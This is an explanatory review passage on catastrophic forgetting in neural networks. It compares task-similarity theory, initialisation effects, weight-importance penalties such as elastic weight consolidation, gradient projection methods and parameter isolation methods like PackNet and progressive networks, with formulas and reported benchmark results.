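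Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, trained a student network on one teacher network and then on another. Each teacher had one hidden neuron and the student had two, enough to copy both. The student used the same input weights throughout but had separate output weights for each task, so the experimenters had to tell it which task it was doing. They measured the teachers' similarity by V, the cosine of the angle between their input weights, which is 0 when the weights are at right angles and 1 when they are identical.

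Forgetting, measured as the rise in first-task error after the switch, was small at V = 0 and V = 1 and largest in between. At V = 1, the error rose quickly and then levelled off at a fairly low value. At V = 0, it did not rise at first and later rose only a little. Ramasesh and colleagues had found the same peak at intermediate similarity in image classifiers in 2020.

Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, explained the peak by a trade-off between reusing a neuron and activating a new one. The title refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that someone whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail. After the first task, one of the student's neurons matches the first teacher and the other is almost inactive. What happens next depends on the similarity of the second teacher:

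- At V = 0, the inactive neuron learns the second teacher. The specialised neuron moves slightly and then returns.
- At V = 1, the specialised neuron moves for a while, returns and serves both tasks. The other neuron stays mostly inactive.
- In between, the student turns the specialised neuron part of the way towards the new teacher and uses the spare neuron to make up the difference. Turning the specialised neuron damages the first task.

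Two opposing trends produce the peak. The more similar the teachers were, the faster the specialised neuron moved after the switch, but the less damage its reuse could do. As a simple illustration, if the tendency to reuse the neuron were V and the damage from reusing it were 1 − V, their product would be 0 at V = 0 and V = 1 and peak at V = 0.5.

Lee and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They trained a two-layer network to tell two classes apart, then trained it on blends of the old pictures and new ones in varying proportions. Ablation showed that the first task depended mostly on one or two neurons, and these generally mattered more for the second task when the tasks were more alike. The test is less exact than the one with teachers, because blending changes the pictures as well as the answers, and even unblended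 pictures of clothing share features such as edges.

Replay also worked worst at intermediate similarity. In the teacher–student experiment, the researchers mixed in examples from the first teacher throughout training on the second. This worked very well when the tasks were very similar or very different. At intermediate similarity, the student learned so slowly that one restarted from random weights and trained on the same mixture did better on both tasks. So access to old data does not remove the difficulty when the network starts from weights that suit only the first task.

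A single number such as V also doesn't distinguish the features a task needs from how the network uses them. Telling odd digits from even ones can use the same features as telling digits up to 4 from larger ones, with different output weights. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but can use the same output weights. Lee and colleagues (2021) varied feature similarity and output-weight similarity separately in wider networks. With one held fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate value of the other.

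The results also depended on when forgetting was measured. Forgetting at the end of training was lowest when the two tasks were identical, but peak forgetting during training was lowest when the tasks had unrelated features and identical output weights. Nearly identical tasks could cause a large error that later training corrected, so an experiment that stops early can rank pairs of tasks differently from one that runs to the end.

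### How the starting weights affect specialisation

The trade-off between reuse and activation assumes that the first task leaves one neuron specialised and another free. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* that whether this happens depends strongly on the network's initial weights.

They first analysed a linear network, whose neurons output their weighted sums unchanged, with two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron forms a pathway with its own input weights w and output weight h. The imbalance of a pathway, λ, is its squared output weight minus the sum of its squared input weights:

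λ = h² − |w|²

This quantity stays constant throughout training. If the inputs are standardised, a pathway's learning speed depends on:

k = √(4s² + λ²)

Here s is the strength of the part of the input-answer relation that the network has not yet learned. With s = 1, a balanced pathway (λ = 0) has k = 2, while a pathway with λ = 3 has k ≈ 3.6. As the faster pathway learns, it lowers s for the other one, slowing it further. If the faster pathway finishes before the slower one has learned much, a single neuron does the whole task and the other stays free. If the two imbalances are close, both neurons learn part of the task, so neither stays free.

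In small nonlinear student networks, specialisation depended most on how unequal the output weights were at the start. Earlier theory had attributed it to the activation function, holding that neurons with an S-shaped function specialise and that ReLU neurons, which set negative sums to zero, do not. By choosing the starting weights, Jarvis and colleagues produced a ReLU student that specialised and an S-shaped one that did not.

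When the first task left no specialised neuron, the student network reused all its neurons for the second task. It forgot most when the tasks were least alike, and steadily less as they became more similar. The peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity also disappeared in specialised students if their output weights for the second task started out large and unequal. Intermediate similarity is therefore the worst case only for networks that have specialised and can use a spare neuron for the second task. Specialisation reduces forgetting when the tasks are very different. It also made elastic weight consolidation more effective, because that method cannot protect the important weights selectively if all weights are equally important.

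Starting weights may also affect how easy a network is to inspect. Jarvis and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, on images of simple three-dimensional shapes. When the compressing part started with smaller weights in its early layers and larger ones in its last layer, the numbers scored higher on a standard measure of how well each tracks a single property of the picture, and the quality of the reconstructions hardly changed. Jarvis and colleagues present this as preliminary evidence. The theory itself rests on random inputs and very small networks, although a task built from handwritten digits gave similar forgetting curves.

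### Rich and lazy learning

The overall size of the starting weights also affects how tasks overlap. If the weights are large, the hidden layer gives each input a distinctive random pattern before any training, and the network can learn mainly by adjusting its output weights, which theorists call *lazy* learning. If the weights are small, the patterns start close to zero and training has to build them. This *rich* learning tends to produce a few directions that reflect the task's structure.

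*Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) compared 305 people with 305 matched networks. In task A, each learner had to place six imaginary plants on a circular dial, each with one location for summer and another for winter. The rule was a fixed angle between the two locations, so a learner who knew it could work out a plant's winter location from its summer one. Learners then did task B, which had six new plants, before being retested on task A without feedback on winter locations. The rule for task B was either identical to task A's ("Same") or shifted by 30° ("Near") or 180° ("Far").

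The networks were linear, with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. In the main comparison, which used small starting weights, networks in the Near condition completely overwrote rule A and applied rule B to task A's plants at the retest. Networks in the Far condition returned to rule A without any interference. This difference is explained by how the hidden layer represented the two tasks. Networks in the Near condition reused one subspace for both tasks, with an angle of 0° between the tasks' subspaces. In the Far condition, the angle was 90° and the number of directions in use had doubled.

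This agrees with the calculation for output weights. Each plant has its own input, so training on task B's plants does not change the weights from task A's plants to the hidden layer. Training on task B harms performance on task A by changing the output weights, which both tasks share, when both tasks use the same hidden directions.

The Far rule produces separate directions because the network outputs two coordinates for summer and two for winter, and a shift of 180° reverses the sign of only the winter pair. With a rule of 90°, a plant whose summer location is (1, 0) has its winter location at (0, 1), so the full answer is (1, 0, 0, 1). Shifting the rule by 180° changes the answer to (1, 0, 0, −1). Multiplying the matching entries of the two answers and adding the products gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the answers are at right angles. The same holds for every other pair of summer and winter locations.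 The Far condition therefore corresponds to V = 0 in the teacher–student experiments, while the Near condition lies close to V = 1. The three conditions cannot show where between those ends interference is greatest.

Large starting weights in the first layer, which led to lazy learning, could prevent interference even in the Near condition, without any modules or added penalties. Networks with these weights applied rule B at the retest with a probability of only 0.20, compared with 1.0 for the rich networks, which started with small weights. The subspaces for the two tasks were 75° apart on average in the lazy networks, compared with 0.5° in the rich ones.

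### One network compared with two modules

These experiments leave open whether built-in modules would add anything. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the training sequences from the same 305 participants. It compared a single recurrent network of 50 neurons with a modular network of two separate groups of 25. In the modular network, the first group received only task A's plants as input and the second received only task B's, and both groups connected to the same four outputs. The researchers multiplied the usual random initial weights by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 2, which gave about 3,050 trained networks.

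The two designs performed about equally well when the starting weights were large, but when they were small, the single network lost accuracy on task A after learning task B. The loss was greatest in the Far condition, where the tasks were dissimilar. The modular network kept its accuracy throughout. This pattern held for modules of 6 to 50 neurons, for up to three recurrent layers, and when Korte and colleagues added up to half of the possible connections between the modules.

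The modular network's stability follows almost entirely from its wiring. The first group of neurons receives no input during task B, and its activations stay at zero because the neurons have no bias (a constant added to a neuron's summed input) and their activations reset between trials. Gradient steps for task B therefore leave all of the group's weights unchanged, including those leading to the outputs. The four biases of the output layer are the only parameters that both tasks can change. The experiment is more informative about the single network, because it shows when sharing neurons causes harm.

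The modular network also receives the task identity through its input wiring. The benefit was smaller when both groups received all the inputs, so separate recurrent connections account for only part of it.

The study has other limitations. It is a workshop paper and covers only two tasks. The two designs had the same number of neurons, but the single network had 3,100 recurrent and input weights, while the modular one had 1,850. Korte and colleagues also acknowledge that multiplying the starting weights by a constant changes the course of training as well as the number of directions that the hidden layer uses. Their results therefore do not establish that dimensionality itself is the cause, although the title suggests that it is.

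The single network of Korte and colleagues lost the most accuracy in the Far condition with small starting weights, where Holton and colleagues had found no interference in the earlier experiment. Part of this disagreement comes from the measure, because a network that has switched completely to rule B is wrong by 30° in the Near condition and by 180° in the Far condition. But the probability of using rule B, which does not depend on the size of the error, also rose in the Far condition. One set of networks was linear and the other was recurrent with the tanh function, but it is unclear whether this difference explains the rest.

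Korte and colleagues' geometric result is harder to accept. They describe the modular network's subspaces as aligned in the Same condition, partly separate in Near and strongly separate in Far. But if one group is always at zero while the other is active, the two tasks' activations must be at right angles in every condition. The main text and the appendix also define the angle differently, one using the largest angle between the subspaces and the other the smallest. Until someone resolves these inconsistencies, the result is weak evidence that modules arrange tasks by similarity.

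### What separation costs

A module that has never received task A's inputs cannot use what the network learned from them. So Korte and colleagues' modular network showed low transfer in every condition, including the Same condition, where the rule had not changed and a network could have reused its first solution immediately.

Holton and colleagues measured the interference in the Near condition for both networks and people. They used the retest answers to divide the people into "lumpers", who mostly applied rule B to task A's plants, and "splitters", who returned to rule A. Accuracy in the table is 1 − (error / 180°), so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

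| Measure in the Near condition | Rich networks | Lazy networks | Lumpers | Splitters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy on switching to task B | −0.17 | −0.43 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| Winter accuracy on a plant whose winter location they never saw | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on summer locations in task A | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

When the rich networks switched tasks, their loss was 0.17. Applying rule A exactly to the new plants would give the same loss, since 30° is 0.17 of 180°, so these networks had learned a rule that carried over. The lazy networks did much worse on the new plants, and only slightly better than guessing on the plant with the missing winter location. They had learned the individual locations well but hardly learned the rule, so avoiding interference also weakened their generalisation within task A.

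People showed the same trade-off. Splitters kept rule A and remembered individual summer locations better, but adapted less well to task B and were worse at inferring the missing location. Holton and colleagues had no recordings of brain activity, so the similar behaviour does not show that people represent the tasks as the networks do.

Even if forgetting is ignored, reusing weights can hinder learning of the new task when training continues for long enough. In Lee and colleagues' 2021 teacher–student experiments, greater similarity between the teachers sped up learning of the second task just after the switch. Later, students trained on similar teachers got stuck at a moderate error, while those trained on nearly unrelated teachers learned the second task almost perfectly. A student starting from random weights would also have learned it without difficulty.

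## Restricting changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on

A single shared network can forget less if training on a new task avoids weight changes that would harm earlier tasks. Some methods penalise changes to the weights on which earlier tasks most depend. Others remove the harmful part of each gradient step, which restricts the direction of the update but still allows any individual weight to change.

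### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known penalty, elastic weight consolidation. They reasoned that a large network can perform task A equally well with many different settings of its weights, so a setting that also performs task B probably lies near the one that training on A found. Their method has three steps:

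1. Train the network on task A as usual and store the final weights, θ*.
2. Estimate the importance Fᵢ of each weight i for task A.
3. Train on task B with a penalty added to its loss L_B:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The constant λ sets how important the old task is relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. Training on a third task adds a second penalty of the same kind.

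The importance Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the *Fisher information* matrix. For each input from task A and each possible answer, one computes how fast the logarithm of the answer's probability changes with weight i, and squares it. Fᵢ is the average of these squares over the inputs, with each answer counted in proportion to the probability the network gives it. Near a minimum of A's loss, Fᵢ approximates the curvature Hᵢᵢ from the forgetting formula, ½ dᵀHd. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal.

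### What the diagonal leaves out

In the earlier example with two weights, where every entry of H was 2, the move (0.5, 0.5) raised task A's loss by 1 and the move (0.5, −0.5) did not raise it at all. The diagonal estimate gives both moves a penalty of ½ × (2 × 0.5² + 2 × 0.5²) = 0.5, which is too small for the first move and discourages the second even though it is harmless.

The toy network that scored zebras and cars shows the errors this can cause. After training on the zebra, the importance of each output weight is the square of the activation that feeds it, which is 0.25 for neuron A's weight and 1 for neuron B's. If the network then trains on the car with λ = 1, A's weight settles at 0.5, halfway between the old task's value of 1 and the new task's value of 0. B's weight stays at 0.5. The zebra now scores 0.75 instead of 1, and the car scores 0.25 instead of 0. A penalty that used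 the full matrix would let the two weights move together, A's to 0 and B's to 1, which would make both scores correct.

*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a compromise for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It approximates the full matrix with one whose entries are products of pairs of numbers from a single list. Storing this list takes no more space than storing the diagonal. The matrix in the two-weight example has exactly this form, so the approximation would give the correct penalties of 1 and 0.

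Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their importance estimates by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned the Atari game Breakout. Noise that mostly spared the important weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were informative. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect according to the Fisher information did as much damage as the noise that mostly spared the important weights. They concluded that the method underestimated the importance of certain weights.

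### Two other measures of importance

*Synaptic intelligence*, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) proposed in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measures importance while the network learns task A. At each training step, it credits every weight with its share of the fall in the loss. If the gradient for a weight is −0.4 and the weight moves by 0.1, for example, its credit is 0.04. At the end of the task, the method divides the weight's total credit ωᵢ by the square of its net movement Δᵢ:

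Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ)

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. Training on the next task then uses the same kind of spring penalty, with Ωᵢ as the stiffness. In the two-weight example, with very small steps, no ξ and a penalty strength of 1, synaptic intelligence gives both moves a penalty of 1. That is correct for (0.5, 0.5) but too high for (0.5, −0.5), which does not increase the earlier task's loss.

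*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) measures a weight's importance by how sensitive the network's output is to it, calculated as the average size of the output's gradient with respect to that weight. Because the calculation doesn't use the loss, it needs no correct answers and can use whatever inputs the network receives after training. The paper's example is a surveillance camera in a fixed position, whose network could protect what it needs for that view and forget the rest.

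For speed, Aljundi and colleagues usually use the sum of the squared outputs instead of the list of outputs. This can miss a weight that matters. If two classes both score 1, changing a weight might raise one score and lower the other by the same small amount. The sum of squares would stay almost the same, although the change could decide which class the network predicts.

All three methods square the change in each weight separately, which removes its sign, so they cannot distinguish two changes that cancel out from two that add up.

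They differ more in how they treat tasks that the network has learned well. Suppose a network gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 90%, and a weight directly shifts that answer's score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The weight's Fisher information is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. At a probability of 99%, it falls to about 0.01. Many implementations use the *empirical Fisher*, a version that takes less computation because it counts only the correct answer. Its value falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 over the same change. The penalty can therefore become very weak once the network is confident.

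*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) attributes elastic weight consolidation's underestimates of importance to these vanishing gradients, and proposes correcting the scores used in the calculation. It also reports that memory-aware synapses have the opposite fault and protect irrelevant weights. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) first chooses which aspects of the network's behaviour to preserve, then derives the penalty from that choice. The resulting penalties matched or improved on elastic weight consolidation in classification, image segmentation, language, forecasting and diffusion models, and did better than the correction described above.

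Synaptic intelligence avoids the vanishing gradients because it tracks how much each weight contributes to reducing the loss throughout training. But Aljundi and colleagues point out that, in a pretrained network, it underestimates the importance of weights that are already useful and barely change during task A.

### Protecting directions instead of weights

*Orthogonal gradient descent* allows any weight to change, provided that the combined change has little effect on old outputs. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, take a sample of task A's examples after training and compute the gradient of the correct answer's score for each one. These gradients are the directions in weight space that change the old scores fastest. The method turns them into directions v₁, v₂ and so on that have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another.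 It then removes those directions from every gradient g for task B:

g′ = g − Σⱼ (g · vⱼ) vⱼ

Here g · vⱼ multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the products.

In the toy network, the zebra's direction for the output weights is its pair of activations, (0.5, 1). The car's gradient is (0.25, 0), and removing the part along the zebra's direction leaves (0.2, −0.1). With a step size of 1, the weight leaving A falls from 1 to 0.8 and the weight leaving B rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The zebra still scores exactly 1, while the car's score improves from 0.5 to 0.4. Further steps lead to weights of 0 and 1, the solution that elastic weight consolidation did not reach.

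In a deeper network, the protected directions shift as the weights change, but orthogonal gradient descent keeps using the ones it stored at the end of task A. It therefore needs small steps. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that the method resists forgetting in an idealised form of lazy learning, in which these directions stay fixed. Networks that build new features during training do not meet this condition.

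*Gradient projection memory* stores directions in each layer's activations instead. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, use the fact that a gradient step changes a layer's weights only along the activations that enter the layer. After each task, their method:

1. runs a sample of the task's examples through the network and records the activations entering each layer;
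2. finds the smallest set of directions that accounts for a chosen share of those activations, such as 95% of their total squared size;
3. adds these directions to the memory and removes them from all later gradients.

If the stored directions covered the old activations completely, every layer would respond to old inputs exactly as before, however large the update steps, because each layer would pass unchanged activations to the next. In practice, covering a larger share of the old activations reduces interference but leaves less room for new tasks. After the network had trained on five dissimilar image datasets, the memory had used 78% of the available space, and once the memory is full, the network cannot learn anything new.

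Neither projection method assigns weights or neurons to tasks. One neuron can serve every task, as long as new training changes its weights only in combinations that leave the network's output on old inputs unchanged. A network that forgets little under gradient projection may therefore have no specialised neurons, and ablating a single neuron could harm several tasks.

### Results with and without task identity

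Most early tests used *permuted MNIST*, a series of tasks that each apply a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of handwritten digits. The network always classifies the same ten digits and is not told which task it is doing, so this is a domain-incremental test. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that ordinary training forgot the earlier shuffles. A penalty that protected all weights equally reduced forgetting but left the network unable to learn the next shuffle properly. Elastic weight consolidation retained the old tasks and learned the new ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the reduction in forgetting in a study with the same title as the original paper, but found that the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

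Saha, Garg and Roy compared several methods on the same sequences of tasks. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. The replay method had about as much memory as the maximum gradient projection could use.

| Tasks | Task identity | Elastic weight consolidation | Replay | Gradient projection memory | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixel shuffles of MNIST | Withheld | 89.97% | 87.24% | 93.91% | 96.70% |
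| 10 groups of classes from CIFAR-100 | Given | 68.80% | 71.73% | 72.48% | 79.58% |
| 20 groups of classes from miniImageNet | Given | 52.01% | 58.94% | 60.41% | 69.46% |
| 5 different image datasets | Given | 88.64% | 88.31% | 91.22% | 91.54% |

On miniImageNet, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 12 percentage points under elastic weight consolidation and by almost nothing under gradient projection. Saha, Garg and Roy also tested gradient projection on 20 tasks, each made up of related CIFAR-100 classes, and compared its accuracy with published figures for training a separate network on each task. The separate networks averaged 61.00% accuracy, against 57.72% for gradient projection, but used 20 times as many weights.

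These rankings depend heavily on the experimental settings. On five pixel shuffles, Farajtabar and colleagues report averages of 88.4% for orthogonal gradient descent, 80.6% for elastic weight consolidation and 79.6% for no safeguard. Saha, Garg and Roy used ten shuffles and a network of the same size, and found that elastic weight consolidation did better than orthogonal gradient descent, at 89.97% against 82.56%. Differences in the number of tasks, the step size and the penalty strength could all contribute. Farajtabar and colleagues also report that every method they tested performed poorly on very dissimilar tasks, such as digits rotated by more than 90 degrees.

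In a more demanding test by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, an agent learned ten Atari games in repeated blocks. Its score on each game was capped at 1, the level of human play, and its total was the sum of these scores. The total stayed below 1 with ordinary training, but the agent learned several games with elastic weight consolidation, although it did not match ten separate networks. It also inferred which game it was playing, and telling it the game helped only modestly. Besides the penalty, the agent had other safeguards, since it replayed recent experience from each game and had a few parameters reserved for each one.

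A comparison by van de Ven and colleagues showed that penalties on changing important weights do very badly in class-incremental tests. Saha, Garg and Roy found that their gradient projection method did worse in this setting than a method that replays generated examples, and they believe that some replay is unavoidable there.

Even if a network's scores for old classes were perfectly protected, it could still confuse those classes with new ones. Suppose that a network learns the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and that its scores for 0 and 1 on the old pictures never change. The second task includes no pictures of a 0, so the network isn't trained to give them a low score for 2. Replay makes this training possible by mixing examples of the old digits with the new ones.

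Elastic weight consolidation is still used as a baseline for language models, for example in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026), which compares continual-learning methods. Wiest's results suggest that other penalties can match or beat it on language tasks, but ranking penalties does not show how much a language model still forgets. The early results on digits and small photographs are poor evidence on that question, because a large pretrained model starts with many abilities that no one has listed as separate tasks.

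### What importance values tell someone inspecting a network

Importance values give every weight a score for every task, which is close to the record that Räuker and colleagues hoped would help people interpret networks. For example, the scores show which weights the zebra task is sensitive to, but not whether a given weight helps to detect stripes, legs or grass.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the scores to study how a network divides its weights between tasks. They trained networks with elastic weight consolidation on two versions of the digit task and measured how much the versions' Fisher information overlapped in each layer. When the versions differed only in a shuffled central square of 8 × 8 pixels, they depended on similar weights throughout the network. When the square covered 26 × 26 of the 28 × 28 pixels, the overlap was small in the early layers and larger near the output.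 This makes sense because the inputs were now very different but the ten possible answers were the same.

Zenke and colleagues similarly compared importance scores across pixel shuffles. Under ordinary training, the scores in the second hidden layer became more correlated from task to task. With synaptic intelligence they stayed largely uncorrelated, which Zenke and colleagues took as a sign that new tasks used different weights. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because synaptic intelligence assigns importance only to weights that move, and its penalty holds the old tasks' important weights nearly still. Those weights would therefore score close to zero on a new task even if it relied heavily on them. The result shows that *learning* took place in different weights, but not that the finished network uses different weights for each task. The Fisher overlap does not have this flaw, because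 it measures sensitivity after training.

Sensitivity to small changes in a weight also differs from the effect of removing it. By the forgetting formula, setting a single weight w to zero raises the loss by about ½ × H × w², where H is the curvature. Removing a weight of 0.01 with a curvature of 4 would therefore raise the loss by only 0.0002, while removing a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.1 would raise it by 0.05, even though the first weight has 40 times the importance score. Scores for single weights also omit joint effects. In the two-weight example, both weights have the same score, but the scores don't show that the task depends only on their total.

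Memory-aware synapses may be the most practical of these measures for inspecting a network. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) explains that they can be applied to any pretrained network and any unlabelled inputs. Researchers could compute scores for French text and for computer code, then ablate the highest-scoring weights for each and look for a double dissociation.

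## Assigning separate weights or neurons to each task

Some parameter isolation methods reserve individual weights for each task, others reserve whole neurons, and others add new parts to the network.

### Reserving weights

*PackNet* relies on the fact that a trained network can usually lose many of its weights with little harm. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, use the spare weights for new tasks:

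1. Train the network on the first task.
2. In each layer, set the smallest weights to zero, for example the smallest 75%.
3. Retrain the remaining weights on the same task to recover the lost accuracy, then freeze them permanently.
4. For the next task, add a new output layer and train the weights that pruning freed. The frozen weights still take part in the calculation but do not change.
5. Prune only the new task's weights, retrain the ones that remain, and freeze them. Repeat for each further task.

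To run an old task, PackNet applies that task's mask, which sets every weight added later to zero.

If each task keeps 25% of the free weights, the first task takes 25% of the network. The second takes a quarter of the remaining 75%, or 18.75%, and the third takes 14.06%, which leaves 42.19% free. The free share after n tasks is 0.75ⁿ, so the tenth task would get less than 2% of the network. Each task also uses the weights of all earlier tasks, so the third task runs on 57.81% of the network.

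Mallya and Lazebnik started with VGG-16, a large image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and added three tasks: recognising 200 kinds of bird, 196 models of car and 102 kinds of flower. They added the tasks in all six possible orders, three times each, with 75% pruning after every task. The table gives error rates.

| Task | New output layer only | PackNet | Separate network per task |
|---|---|---|---|
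| ImageNet | 28.42% | 30.87% | 28.42% |
| Birds | 36.76% | 24.95% | 22.57% |
| Cars | 56.42% | 15.75% | 13.97% |
| Flowers | 20.50% | 9.75% | 8.65% |
| Total storage | 562 MB | 595 MB | 2,173 MB |

PackNet's accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of the separate networks' on every task, and it used about a quarter of the storage. It lost accuracy on ImageNet only in the first round of pruning, not when the other tasks were added. But it did worse on tasks added later. In a version that pruned only half of the weights after ImageNet, the error on cars was 16.00% when cars were the first task added and 19.91% when they were the third.

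In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) give each weight a random sign and a fixed size, and never train it. They then search for a *supermask*, a mask that makes this random network perform the task. Each weight has a score, which gradient steps adjust, and the mask keeps the weights with the highest scores. The search can succeed because there are so many possible masks, about 10³⁰ for a network with only 100 weights.

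On a series of tasks made from ImageNet, with the task identity given, supermasks averaged 88.68% accuracy and used 101 MB of storage. The upper bound was 92.55%, which required a hundred times the storage of a single network.

### Reserving neurons

*Hard attention to the task* learns which neurons each task should use while it trains the weights. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, describe the following procedure:

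1. For each task, give every hidden neuron i an adjustable number eᵢ. Multiply the neuron's activation by aᵢ = σ(s × eᵢ), where σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1.
2. During each pass through the training data, raise s from nearly 0 to a large value such as 400. At first every aᵢ is about 0.5, so all neurons take part equally. By the end nearly every aᵢ is close to 0 or 1. For example, if eᵢ = 0.02, then aᵢ rises from 0.5 to 0.9997.
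3. Add a penalty to the loss for switching on neurons that no earlier task has used. Reusing a neuron costs nothing.
4. After the task, record for each neuron the largest aᵢ that any task so far has given it. Call this cᵢ.
5. When training on later tasks, multiply the gradient of the weight from neuron j to neuron i by 1 − min(cᵢ, cⱼ).

The last step freezes a weight only if earlier tasks used the neurons at both ends. This is enough to protect those tasks if they used the same neurons. If neuron j was off during an old task, it sends nothing to neuron i, so changing the weight between them doesn't affect that task. If neuron i was off, its input doesn't affect the task either. If one old task used only i and another used only j, the rule freezes the weight between the two neurons even though neither task depends on it.

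Serrà and colleagues tested the method on eight image datasets in random order, repeated the test ten times, and gave every method 7.1 million parameters. They scored each task with a "forgetting ratio":

ratio = (accuracy − chance) / (accuracy when trained on all tasks together − chance) − 1

The ratio is 0 if the network does as well as one trained on all the tasks together, and −1 if it does no better than chance. For example, if chance is 10% and joint training reaches 90%, an accuracy of 85.2% gives a ratio of −0.06. After eight tasks, hard attention had an average ratio of −0.06, compared with −0.25 for elastic weight consolidation and −0.66 for ordinary training.

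The forgetting ratio also falls when a network learns a task badly in the first place. Progressive networks, which train a new subnetwork for each task and freeze the old ones, cannot forget, yet they scored −0.11. They had to divide a fixed number of parameters among eight subnetworks in advance, which limited how well each one could learn.

*Context-dependent gating* picks neurons for each task at random instead of learning masks. In *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) used a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each. For each task, they switched off a random 80% of these neurons during training and the same ones at test time.

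Two tasks then share only 4% of the neurons on average (20% of 20%). But over 100 tasks, each neuron is used for about 20 of them. A weight between the two hidden layers is used only when the neurons at both ends are on, so it is used for about four tasks. Gating therefore reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it, which explains why it had to be combined with a penalty on changing important weights. The table shows average accuracy after training on 100 tasks, each using a different pixel shuffle of the handwritten digits.

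| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 19.1% |
| Gating alone | 61.4% |
| Synaptic intelligence alone | 82.3% |
| Synaptic intelligence and a signal for the task | 89.6% |
| The same, with the network split into five separate parts | 93.1% |
| Synaptic intelligence and gating | 95.4% |

Gating combined with synaptic intelligence scored 13.1 points more than synaptic intelligence alone. But giving the network an extra input that identified the task gained 7.3 points, so separating the neurons may account for less than half of the improvement. The advantage of gating grew with the number of tasks. After 500 shuffles, the combination reached 90.7%, while synaptic intelligence alone fell to 54.9%.

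*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* isolates the effect of the division itself in a smaller experiment. A network trained on two tasks mixed together used different hidden neurons for each. The researchers then imposed a similar division by hand, with signals that pushed each neuron to be active in one task and silent in the other. With this division, the network could train on one task after the other without forgetting the first.

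### Adding new capacity

*Progressive networks* leave the old network as it is and add a new one, called a column, for each task. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, freeze each column after training. A new column can read the old columns' activations but cannot change them. In its basic form, layer i of column k computes:

hᵢ(k) = f( Wᵢ(k) × hᵢ₋₁(k) + Σⱼ Uᵢ(k, j) × hᵢ₋₁(j) )

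Here h is a layer's activations and f is the activation function. The weights W connect the layers within column k, and the weights U connect every earlier column j to column k. Training on the new task changes only column k's W and U.

Rusu and colleagues trained game-playing agents and compared their scores over the whole of training with those of a new network trained only on the target game (100%). On altered versions of Pong, progressive networks with two columns had a median of 169%, compared with 160% for fine-tuning, which continues training the whole old network on the new game. On Atari games the medians were 112% and 110%. Progressive networks thus gained about as much from earlier games as fine-tuning did, without losing the ability to play the old game. Some of that gain did not come from earlier learning, because networks whose first column was frozen at random weights still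 had a median of 131% on Pong.

The drawback is that the network grows with each new task. Ten tasks need ten columns, with connections between all 45 pairs of columns. Rusu and colleagues found that the network used only a fraction of each new column's capacity, and that this fraction shrank as they added columns.

*Dynamically expandable networks* add neurons only when a new task needs them. In *Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks*, Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2017) first connect the new task's output to a few neurons in the last hidden layer. They trace the connections back through the network to find every neuron that feeds into these, and retrain only that part. If the loss is still too high, they add neurons to each layer and use a penalty to remove unnecessary ones. Finally, they duplicate any old neuron whose weights have drifted too far, so that old and new tasks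 each have their own version.

They illustrate the drift with a neuron that detects a zebra's stripes. Later training adapts it to striped T-shirts or fences. Their networks matched or outperformed separate networks for each task, using 11.9% to 60.3% of the parameters. But because the method retrains some shared weights, it cannot guarantee that the network's behaviour on old tasks stays exactly the same.

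### Why forgetting can be exactly zero, and what it costs

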